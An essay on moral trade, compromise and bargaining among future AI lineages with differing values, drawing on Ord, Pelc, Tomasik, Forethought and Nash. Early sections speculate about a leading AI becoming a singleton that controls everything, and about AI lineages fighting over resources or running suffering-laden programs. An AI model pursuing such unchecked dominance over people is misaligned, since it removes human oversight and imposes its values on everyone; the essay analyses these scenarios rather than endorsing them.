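# Moral trade and compromise among AI lineages: can value be kept without a judge?

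## AI lineages with different values, and the question of who decides between them

Moral trade among AI lineages is the idea that a future with several kinds of powerful AI could hold much of what matters morally, even if nobody decides which kind has the best values. An AI lineage is a line of AI systems and their successors that passes on a recognisable set of values. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are rough present-day examples, since each company trains new versions in a series and tries to preserve some of the previous version's character. Future lineages might differ from one another much more. One might try to create as much happiness as possible, while another might try to leave most of the universe untouched. A lineage's or person's value system is what it ultimately wants the world to contain and how it ranks outcomes.

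Values could pass down a lineage in several ways. Developers can train each new model towards the same written principles. A system that does AI research can design its own successor and try to give it the same goals. A system can also copy itself, which preserves its values exactly at first but less reliably as the copies keep learning. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, worries in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that AIs will drift as they reflect and talk to other AIs. He adds that they could swap pieces of their minds directly, as bacteria swap genes, which would blur the borders between lineages. The word "recognisable" therefore matters in the definition. Later members of a lineage need not match the first, but an observer should still be able to tell from what they pursue whose descendants they are.

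### One system or many

Millidge uses "AI monotheism" to mean a future in which one artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work) ends up controlling everything. Writers on AI risk usually call such a system a singleton. Millidge uses "AI polytheism" to mean a lasting balance, or at least a long period, in which many AIs have roughly comparable power. These could range from an oligopoly of a few large systems to a market with almost countless small ones.

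With a singleton, nearly everything depends on one set of values. Developers get a single attempt at alignment, meaning giving the AI the values they intend it to have, while racing their competitors. Property rights then last only as long as the singleton respects them. Having many systems spreads the risk. If the first AGI turns out badly, later and better ones can supersede it, so people get what Millidge calls "multiple shots on goal". He also takes seriously the usual objection to polytheism, that competition may push even well-aligned systems to drop whatever values slow their growth.

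To become a singleton, the leading AI would have to make its lead unbeatable before its rivals catch up. Millidge argues that for this to happen, the time it needs to double its own capability must be much shorter than its lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he thinks is common today, a leader that is a few months ahead gets very few rounds of self-improvement. A leader that could beat any single rival may still lose to several together. He compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where the weaker players gang up on whoever is pulling ahead.

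He leans towards expecting a fairly stable oligopoly. As he admits, the evidence is thin, because there is no direct data on how fast a self-improving AI would improve, and strategy games may be a poor guide to real competition. The argument would fail if the improvement loop were fast enough, or if a leader kept its rivals from settling space. But a future with several surviving lineages is at least plausible, so we can ask how valuable it would be.

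### Diversity as a hedge

Moral uncertainty, or not knowing which values are right, comes in degrees. Someone might put 60% on the view that only happiness matters and 40% on the view that knowledge matters too, even when nobody enjoys having it. Handing the future to one system on the basis of that 60% is a large risk. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists "value lock-in" among the dangers of centralised AI, meaning that whoever is in control could permanently embed values that much of humanity opposes. Keeping several lineages with different values looks like the obvious hedge, much as an investor who can't tell which company will succeed buys shares in ten.

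Splitting the future evenly among lineages hedges against choosing the wrong values, but it may not raise expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose there are ten lineages with ten value systems, exactly one of which is right, and no one knows which. Suppose also that the best possible future is worth 100 and that resources in the wrong hands produce nothing of value. Giving the whole future to one lineage at random has a 10% chance of achieving the full 100, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. An even split gives the right values a tenth of the future for certain, so its expected value is also 1 × 10 = 10.

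So the hedge has gained nothing. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a model with the same result. In that model, once the group in power is large enough to include some people with the right values, adding more people makes the share with the right values more predictable but does not increase its expected size.

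Preferring a sure tenth of the resources to a one-in-ten chance of all of them, because the tenth is safer, implies a claim about how much the tenth is worth. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* defines quantities of value through gambles. If a coin toss between a near-best future ("eutopia") and near-term human extinction is better than a lesser future for sure, then by this definition eutopia is more than twice as good as the lesser future. Anyone who accepts the definition and prefers the sure tenth must therefore hold that a tenth of the resources yields more than a tenth of the value.

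A view has linear returns if each further unit of resources adds the same value, as it does for someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000. Returns diminish if each further unit adds less. A person who wants a flourishing human civilisation in the Milky Way, and has no strong feelings about other galaxies, can get nearly everything they want from a tiny part of the universe. Returns increase if each further unit adds more, as with a colossal monument that is worth little until it is nearly complete. If all the resources are worth 100, a tenth of them is worth 10 on a linear view, about 32 if value grows with the square root of resources, and 1 if it grows with the square. A one-in-ten chance of getting all the resources has an expected value of 10 in all three cases.

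### With a judge and without

For a linear view, then, splitting the future among lineages buys nothing by itself. Something further has to happen.

The choice might be left to a later judge, meaning any person, body or process that decides which value system is best and gives it more of the future. In the ten-lineage example, if the judge picks the right lineage and gives it 90% of everything, the result rises from 10 to 90. If the judge picks a wrong one and divides the remaining tenth among the other nine, the result falls to about 1. Picking at random gives an expected value of exactly 10, the same as without a judge, so the whole gain depends on the judge's ability to tell good values from bad.

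There are reasons to doubt that ability, or at least that everyone would accept the verdict. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that people would probably not come to agree about ethics even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may decline to act on it or even to learn it. If there are none, people who start with different views and reflect in different ways have no common answer to reach. In the essay's example, two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best, and they might not.

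Judging between lineages may still be possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and a judge needs a good procedure rather than universal agreement. But someone has to pick the procedure, and the lineages that expect to lose under it have strong reason to object.

Suppose nobody ever chooses between the lineages. Each keeps its share, spends it on what it values most, and trades with the others wherever they want different things. Forethought's example involves a majority with common-sense views, who want a wonderful civilisation, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible across the whole universe. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want, and nobody has to find out who is right. Moral trade among lineages raises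 the question of how much of what matters could survive with no judge at any stage.

AI lineages without a judge can still have an authority over them in the form of a referee, a body or mechanism that enforces agreements without ranking the parties' values. A court can do this when it enforces a contract between a vegan and a butcher. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* defends something like this for AI, a framework of voluntary cooperation in which many systems with many goals hold one another in check and nobody has to assess precisely whose goals are good. Its model is the US Constitution, whose framers, in the chapter's account, were trying to avoid tyranny rather than reach the best outcome. The chapter also claims that as long as AIs pursue their goals in a voluntary world with many powers, people "need not worry about their goal structure". That seems too strong, because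 a lineage could fill its own share of the universe with suffering without breaking any agreement.

Each party to a possible deal also has to consider what it could expect without one, which is called its disagreement point. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake. Each side values victory at 100 on its own scale, so if they fight for control with even odds, each has a disagreement point of 50. If the welfarists instead choose the methods of reducing suffering that do least damage to what the ecologists care about, each side gets 60 for certain, so both should accept this compromise. But if the ecologists would win the fight 80% of the time, their disagreement point is 80, and they should reject an offer of 60.

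Power therefore matters even when no one judges between the lineages. Millidge suggests in a footnote that rival AIs could escape a stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their relative power on Earth, which he calls an obvious equilibrium. He may be right, but the stronger lineage would get the larger share whether or not its values were better.

The hedge works only if at least one lineage with resources to spend holds the right values, or something close to them. Forethought lists concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade because the fewer people who hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. *Value fragility and AI takeover* raises the harder question of whether a world of many AIs should reassure anyone whose exact values get no share of the power.

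### Who has defended the argument

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, in which AI lineages are the parties, moral uncertainty is the motive and there is no final judge. Parts of it appear in different places.

Forethought's essay on moral diversity comes closest to addressing this question, although it is about human powerholders. In one of its models, space is auctioned after a period of explosive AI progress. Most bidders compete for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and a rare person with the right values can buy a great many of them even if no one else recognises that this person is right. The essay also describes a benefit from "champions" who develop a rare moral view and persuade other powerholders of it. This benefit is hard to classify as judging or not judging, because nobody reallocates anything by decree, but the gain depends on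 the others recognising a good argument. Applying either model to AI takes some care, because the essay assumes that powerholders differ about as much as two randomly chosen living humans do. Ten AI lineages that grew out of similar training data might differ much less, in which case having ten of them would be a weaker hedge than it seems.

Philosophers have made related arguments about people. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, the outline of a paper in progress, suggest that a mix of moral temperaments (the warrior for justice, the kind and empathetic person) may be better than uniformity. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post on a draft of their work, describes two benefits. People who care intensely about different things together do more kinds of good, and people who explore odd moral visions occasionally hit on one that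 others later recognise as a real advance. Only the second benefit requires something like a judge, since a society has to sort the few advances from the many mistakes. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, likewise treats moral diversity as a resource that free societies use to discover better ways of living. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue for diverse groups of AI agents, but for the sake of scientific breakthroughs rather than as a hedge against moral error.

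Other arguments for having many AIs are based on safety or moral disagreement. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* prefers a "Plural" world to a "Singleton" because broad access to AI would make the world more resilient. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* warns against imposing one all-purpose morality on every AI and calls for the greatest possible diversity of models. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* doubts that universal moral agreement is possible or even useful, and sketches a world of diverse AGIs with boundaries between them. A related point, published by Google DeepMind (2020), is that even if researchers became very confident in a single moral theory, other people would still disagree with it, so finding the "true" principles is not the main challenge. These are reasons not to appoint a judge, but they don't establish how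 much value would survive without one.

Moorhouse addressed that more directly when answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He described a person who expects other people's values to guide most of the future but still expects the future to be great by their own values, because each side would give up little to let the other have what it wants. He thinks that outlook may be less tenable than it first appears, though not "totally doomed".

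## What moral trade is

People who disagree about morality can sometimes make a deal that both of them think improves the world. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer so much in the modern meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and that Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty.

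Neither would have done this alone. Victoria cares about the poor, but only enough to give about $100 a year. Paul's new diet brings in several hundred dollars a year for the poor, which he thinks is well worth the small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Direct opponents can trade too. In Ord's other main case, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and her co-worker Christopher is about to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. An onlooker points out that the gifts would cancel each other out, so they give the money instead to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support.

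To see why they should agree, suppose each values a dollar for their own campaign at +1, a dollar for the other campaign at −1 and a dollar for Oxfam at +0.4. Without the deal, each expects 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. With it, each gets 2,000 × 0.4 = 800. The deal can still be worthwhile if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each expects 1,000 − 500 = 500 without the deal, which is still less than 800. In that case, they should refuse only if a dollar to Oxfam is worth less than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign. Their planned donations needn't be equal either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 of it and he could still give his campaign the other $9,000.

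Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He calls it pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. For example, the trade is mixed if Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat and the stranger gains only money. The distinction might disappear for an AI lineage with no private comforts to spend money on, since it would spend any payment on its values.

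### Outcomes, duties and character

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, are the most natural moral traders because most of them don't care who brings about a good outcome.

Deontologists, who think of morality mainly in terms of duties and prohibitions, have more reason to hesitate. They can't accept a deal that requires them to do something they think is forbidden. A deontologist might also think that not eating meat herself matters far more than getting Paul to stop. Ord replies that if she avoids meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably cares at least a little about the suffering other people cause. Under some duty-based theories, Paul's giving up meat would also have little moral worth, because he does it to help the poor and not out of compassion for animals. But Ord points out that the threat of prison gives people a non-moral reason not to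 murder, and preventing murders this way presumably has some value even under these theories.

Virtue ethicists care about good character, which a deal can't directly produce. Ord answers with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. A year of vegetarian meals might make Paul more compassionate.

The parties most eager to trade may also be the least reliable. Most forms of consequentialism imply that Victoria should keep her 1% for animal charities once Paul has done his part, if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it wouldn't hurt her reputation. A deontologist who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise would be a safer partner.

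### Two problems of trust

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and Paul can't see her bank account. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust, meaning trust that the other side is doing what it promised. To deal with this, Paul can ask for donation receipts at the end of the tax year and call off the deal if there aren't any. They can also each put money in escrow with a third party and lose it if they cheat.

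Victoria also needs counterfactual trust, the belief that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. This is harder to establish, because Paul may not know this himself and no contract can settle it. Monitoring him for many years makes the problem worse, since over time it gets harder to say what he would have done without the deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for deals that last a year or so between friends or people of known good character.

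The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) observes that shoppers rarely face this problem, since nobody buying milk worries that the shop would have given it away for free. Donors do face it, because a charity that claims to save a life for a certain sum implies that nobody else would have paid.

A busy market in moral promises could encourage people to behave worse. If enough buyers were paying for vegetarianism, some people might eat meat just to sell a promise to stop. Ord accepts that this could use up much of the gain, but he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people who believed their offers were doing harm would stop making them. That depends on buyers noticing the harm, and a buyer who sees one person give up meat may never learn who started eating it in the hope of being paid.

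### What separates it from its neighbours

Ordinary trade depends on differences in needs, tastes or resources. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the world is better for it, but Ord doesn't count this as moral trade because their different needs made the swap possible. Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, gives a harder case in an early draft, *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?* A Jewish employee works on Christmas so that a Christian colleague can have the day off, and the Christian works on Shabbat in return. Pelc classes this as ordinary trade because neither colleague wants to change how the other worships. In a moral trade, he argues, each side would prefer that the other shared its beliefs. Ord's definition seems to include the shift swap, since different religious duties made it possible. This wider reading suits AI lineages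 better, because two lineages that each care only about their own part of space would be in the same position as the two colleagues, and could still help each other do what they think is right.

In a compromise, each side accepts part of what it wanted instead of fighting for everything. Rebecca and Christopher could have compromised by backing a weaker gun bill. Instead, they left the bill's chances unchanged and gained on something else. Some deals are both trades and compromises. Ord imagines two people who spend Sunday afternoons on separate moral projects and would get much more done together. If they agree to work together on one project one Sunday and the other the next, they are trading Sundays, but they are also compromising, because each project gets half of their shared time.

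The trade differs from persuasion because Paul can keep his side of the deal while still thinking that animals don't matter. But if his new habits persuade him that they do, Victoria may be keeping her side in return for something he would now do anyway.

Voting can impose a result on people who voted against it, while any party can turn down a trade. Politicians combine the two when they exchange votes. An independent senator might back several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. She and the government both agree to the deal, but the laws they pass bind everyone else too.

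Paying someone to drop a threat can look like a moral trade. In an example from *Counterfactual Trust*, your neighbour is thinking of adding a second storey that would block your view of the sea, and offers not to build it if you pay her. If she really wants the extra storey but you value the view more, paying her leaves both of you better off. If she came up with the plan only to get money out of you, it is extortion. To tell the two apart, you would have to know what she would have done if nobody could pay her, which is the problem of counterfactual trust again.

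### Deals people have tried

Vote swapping is the best-known attempt at moral trade among ordinary citizens. In the 2000 US presidential election, some voters preferred the Democrat Al Gore and others the Green candidate Ralph Nader, but many in both groups wanted to keep out the Republican George W. Bush. A vote for Gore in a safe state was very unlikely to change the result. Nader mainly needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding, so a vote for him was equally useful in any state. A Gore supporter in a safe state could agree to vote for Nader if a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched people for such swaps in 2000 and 2004, and Ord reports that thousands of people could post offers. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that honest swaps with no money involved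 were legal.

RePledge, a website built for the 2012 election, would have let Democratic and Republican donors make the kind of trade Rebecca and Christopher made over gun campaigns. Donors would name a party and a charity. The site would match the two parties' donations, send the matched sums to the charities and pass any remainder to the party that had raised more. It never processed a trade, and accounts differ on why. According to Ord, the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for advice, and the site came down, presumably because the legal questions remained open. Pelc writes that the commission approved the plan but the founder couldn't raise the roughly $2 million he needed.

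Governments and large charities have had more success. In 1987 Conservation International, an environmental organisation, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such "debt-for-nature" swaps since then. He also cites the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. In Ord's terms these look mostly like mixed trades, with moral gains on one side and mainly financial gains on the other.

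### Would people agree to it?

Pelc put hypothetical deals to Americans in two survey experiments. The first had 2,244 respondents, with quotas for party, sex and age. Each imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite one. The two could agree to give both sums instead to a charity the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental group. The deal appealed to 86.2% of the half who considered donations to the Democrats and Republicans, and to 73% of the half who considered donations to pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

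Pelc also asked for people's main worry about the deal:

| Main worry | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 136 | 155 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |

Distrust was the most common worry about both kinds of deal. But on abortion, more people raised one of the two moral objections (329) than mainly distrusted Taylor (256).

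In the second experiment, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, with 2,139 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. He also replaced the charity with public park conservation, which he expected people to feel less strongly about. About 83% still agreed to the deal. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%), but it made almost no difference whether the imaginary opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan. In theory, a committed opponent should be a better trading partner, since getting them to hold back is worth more. Pelc suggests that people's dislike of committed opponents may have cancelled this out.

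Completing an imaginary trade did not significantly improve people's attitudes to the other party. The abstract of another version, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may itself reduce polarisation, but the draft's results don't support that yet.

These agreement rates probably overstate how many people would really trade. Nobody gave up any money, and refusing to help a children's hospital may have felt mean. Still, the surveys suggest most people don't find the idea outrageous, even when the subject is abortion.

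### Parties who refuse

Some people won't trade certain values at any price. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members think it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods. In their experiments, people reacted with moral outrage to proposals that put a price on such values, and tried to reaffirm their commitment to those values. The researchers' theory predicts that simply considering such an offer can make a person feel tainted.

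Improving an offer can increase opposition to it when it asks people to give up something they hold sacred. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. In one experiment, settlers considered giving up 99% of the West Bank. Some read only that deal, others read that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years, and the rest read that the Palestinians would also give up their own sacred claim to a right of return. Among settlers who thought that giving up land could never be right, whatever the benefit, the money increased anger and support for violent opposition. Among settlers who opposed the deal but didn't hold the land sacred, the money softened opposition, as an economist would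 expect. Palestinian students showed the same split.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. Among students with such values, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, even though it added no material benefit. Sacred values may therefore be a bigger obstacle to buying someone off than to pure moral trade, in which each side gives up something for the other's moral cause. But the study measured anger and support for violence, and a less angry person might still refuse the deal.

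How a trade is described also affects whether people accept it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a forbidden trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values. But when Pelc tried to make moral trade seem normal by telling some respondents that members of Congress routinely trade votes, they became less willing to deal with Taylor. The effect was stronger among people who leaned towards duty-based morality and disappeared among those who leaned towards consequentialism.

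A community that wants to pass on its values unchanged might have good reason to refuse to trade them. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) found across seven studies with 2,785 participants that people treated a sacred value as less sacred after seeing someone use it for personal benefit. The same reason could apply to an AI lineage if its values can erode in this way, but nobody knows whether they can.

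You might also refuse a trade because dealing with a wrongdoer may seem to make you complicit in the wrong. How serious this worry is depends on what each side has to do. A pro-life donor who sends her $100 to a children's hospital hasn't helped anyone get an abortion, though she has agreed to withhold money from a cause she thinks is vital. Someone who swaps votes goes further by voting for the other person's candidate.

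The worry is stronger if the trade gives the wrongdoer something useful. Suppose one lineage runs painful experiments on conscious beings and offers to halve the number of experiments if another lineage, which wants them stopped, gives it computing power. Accepting would reduce the suffering, but some of the remaining experiments might run on the computing power traded away. A consequentialist would probably accept. A deontologist who thinks it is forbidden to supply the means of torture would have to refuse, even though more victims would then suffer. The deontologist could accept only if the second lineage could instead offer something that was no use for the experiments.

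### Whose standards measure the gain

Victoria and Paul can trade without settling whether animals matter. Ord pictures the possible deals as points on a graph with one axis for each party's moral view. Both parties should welcome any deal that is higher on both axes than the disagreement point. Nobody has to convert one party's scores into the other's. If you multiplied all of Christopher's scores by a thousand, the gun deal would still be good for him and just as good for Rebecca. A judge would need a way to add the two scores to find the total gain, and Ord doubts that a sensible one exists.

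But a gain by both parties' standards need not be a gain by the correct standards, if there are any. Suppose one lineage wants as many works of art as possible, another wants as many mathematical proofs as possible, and they swap resources so that each can produce more. Both use vast numbers of conscious digital workers, who suffer, and neither lineage thinks this matters. If suffering does matter, the trade could be a disaster even though both parties count it as a gain. Even without the workers, the trade would be worthless if only friendship had value.

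One of Pelc's theoretical results has the same problem. He argues that if everyone cared about a different issue and could trade without obstacles, they could do as well as a population that agreed on a single issue, because everyone would get full cooperation on their own issue. But he measures success by people's own values, so a population that agreed on a terrible mistake would do as well as one that agreed on the truth.

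Ord admits that a trade can make things worse on the moral views of people outside it, but he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. He argues that even if nobody holds the correct moral view, people's views probably cluster near it, so improving the world by their standards is more likely to improve it by the correct standard than to make it worse. He adds that if everyone's views did point the wrong way, reasoning well and having a strong will would also make things worse, so it would be unfair to blame trade.

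This is a reasonable defence of trade among people, but it gives less support to trade as a substitute for a judge. If the traders' views are only roughly right, each trade could be a small improvement and still miss most of what matters. Lineages with similar training might also share a mistake. In the example of art and proofs, a third lineage that cared about the workers could offer the other two something in return for treating the workers well. Without such a lineage, the other two have no reason to change how they treat the workers.

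## Where the gains come from and how a bargain divides them

Two parties can both gain from a swap if each gives up things that are worth more to the other. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, illustrates this with Bill and Jack, who have no money but can barter. Bill owns five objects worth 12 to him in total, and Jack owns four worth 6 to him. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack but only 2 to Bill. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then has objects worth 24 to him, and Jack has objects worth 11 to him, although nobody has made anything new.

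AI lineages could trade stars and galaxies for the same reason. How much they could gain depends on how their value systems differ, and how they would share the gain depends largely on what each could get without a deal.

### Differences that leave room for trade

Some of today's reasons for trading may fade. Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen, and they might disagree less if they all had superintelligent advisers. But in their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences between groups that could last even in a technologically mature society: which resources they want, where they want them, when they want them, and how much risk they will accept.

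Different projects need different materials. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to run simulations of happy lives and another that wants only paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal for an AI. The first mainly needs stars for energy, and the second mainly needs planets for iron and carbon. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets, and each faction values the kind it needs at 10 apiece and the other kind at 1. Winning a fight for everything would be worth 1,100, so at even odds each faction expects 550 from fighting. If the first instead takes all the stars and the second all the planets, each gets 1,000.

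Location matters to the common-sense majority, who would be happy with the Milky Way, but not to the total utilitarians. As a rough example, suppose there are 1,000 reachable galaxies, the majority places 99% of its value on the Milky Way, and the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If the majority would win a contest for everything 90% of the time, it can expect a score of 90 out of 100, and the utilitarians can expect 10. If the majority instead takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, they get 99 and 99.9 respectively. The majority could hold out for a tenth of the distant galaxies, but that would add only 0.1 to its score. The utilitarians do so well, despite being weaker, because the majority places almost no value on the galaxies they want. They would do much worse if the majority came to want distant galaxies too.

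A lineage that wants to help people who are alive now needs resources soon, while a more patient one could wait in return for a larger share later. Lineages can also trade when their attitudes to risk differ. Even a very advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a lineage that doesn't mind the risk could accept claims to such galaxies and leave safer ones to its partner.

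The parties may also care about different issues. Pelc describes a vegetarian who doesn't mind what software she uses and an advocate of open-source software who doesn't mind what he eats. For a year, she gives up proprietary software and he gives up meat, and neither sacrifices much. Pelc warns that such deals become harder to find in a polarised society, because people's views on religion, culture and morality line up with their party, leaving fewer separate issues to trade. The same could happen to lineages if one big disagreement determined their views on everything else.

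Finally, some ways of reaching a goal may do less damage to other people's goals than others. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains its robots with an algorithm that works very well but makes them suffer, and robot welfarists want to ban it. The two sides settle on a law that allows the algorithm only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. Tomasik imagines similar deals on a much larger scale. If many factions run programs that contain suffering, a faction that cares mainly about preventing suffering could give them stars and planets in return for using painless programs that take slightly more resources to run.

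### Using the same resources twice

So far each party has ended up with different things, but two lineages can sometimes share the same resources. Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both, even when the best use of those resources on one view is mostly worthless on the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

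These beings would be a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more value systems. A hybrid good differs from what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* calls a moral public good, something many people want for moral reasons, though each may value it too little to pay for it alone.

Suppose one AI lineage values bliss, another values wisdom, and each controls half the resources. If they work separately, each gets 50% of what it could have had with everything. If they pool their resources to create beings that produce 80% as much bliss as the best pure-bliss design and 80% as much wisdom as the best pure-wisdom design, each gets 80%. But if the combined design achieves only 40% of each, both do better working separately.

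Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids would usually be good enough when both views have linear returns, since each view's best design may be very specific. A mind that produces as much bliss as possible per unit of energy might have no capacity left for wisdom. Other pairs of views conflict more directly. Forethought's essay on moral diversity mentions people who want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, people who want to keep space untouched, and people who want societies full of copies of themselves. No two of these groups could both get most of what they want from the same galaxy.

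Lineages with different values can be better trading partners than lineages with similar ones. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both value spiritual worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could build her temples where they would do little harm to Claudia's forests, and Claudia could protect forests without interrupting anyone's prayers. But Annie and Bob both want people's devotion, and they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. So each of them probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with the other.

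An outcome can be good even when the gains from trade are small. Suppose Annie and Bob each convert half of the world's worshippers. If Annie thinks worship of Bob's god is half as good as worship of her own, she gets 75% of what she wants without trade. If she thinks it is worthless, she gets 50%. Two AI lineages with similar training might have little to trade, but they would lose less from sharing the future if each saw some value in the other's goals.

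### A deal instead of a fight

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to control the first AGI, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. A welfarist victory could end most wild habitats, while an ecologist victory would preserve all the suffering in them. With even odds, each side expects 50 out of 100 from the race, but 60 from a compromise.

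A compromise can be worth that much because the ecologists don't value everything in nature equally. Many of them care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't depend on. They could also keep some members of every species and add robot animals or simulations that don't suffer. Not every ecologist would be content. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were real predators in his woods and said he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". But the typical ecologist might think the package is about 60% as good as victory.

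The figure of 60 is only a rough illustration. To find out what deals are possible, we need to know how much the ecologists lose each time the welfarists gain something. Tomasik uses the formula D = 100 − A²/100, where A is the animal welfarists' score and D is the deep ecologists'. The ecologists lose little at first, because the welfarists start with the animals the ecologists care about least. Raising A from 0 to 10 lowers D by 1 point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers D by 19. This curve is called a frontier because, from any point on it, neither side can gain without the other losing. Both sides could get about 61.8 on it.

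Tomasik's figures assume that the fight does no damage. A destructive war would lower what both sides could expect without a deal, which would make a deal more valuable. He compares this to two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. The seals could take 50 each and avoid injury.

They might still fight if they disagreed about who would win. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. No deal on the curve gives both 70, because if the welfarists get 70, the ecologists get only 51. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, but perfect information would be hard to get, even for AIs.

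### Nash's way of dividing the gain

Now suppose the ecologists would win 80% of the time. The disagreement point is then A = 20 and D = 80. The welfarists gain from any deal that gives them more than 20, and the ecologists gain as long as the welfarists get less than about 44.7. Self-interest alone doesn't determine which deal in that range they reach. If the welfarists insist on 30 and the ecologists believe they won't budge, the ecologists do best to accept, which gives them 91. The same is true if the welfarists insist on 40, which gives the ecologists 84.

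Nash's answer is to choose the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(A − 20) × (D − 80)

Replacing D with 100 − A²/100 gives:

(A − 20) × (20 − A²/100)

The product is largest where its rate of change is zero, which happens when:

20 + 0.4A − 0.03A² = 0

The positive solution is A = 33.3, which makes D = 88.9. Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain 13.3 and the ecologists gain 8.9. Tomasik finds nearly the same answer using a table in steps of two, where the best entry is about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. Points on the two groups' scales can't be compared, so the welfarists' larger gain doesn't mean they got the better deal.

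Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

- The parties never settle for a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
- The deal doesn't change if one party measures its value in different units.
- If the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, the parties gain equally.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they had rejected.

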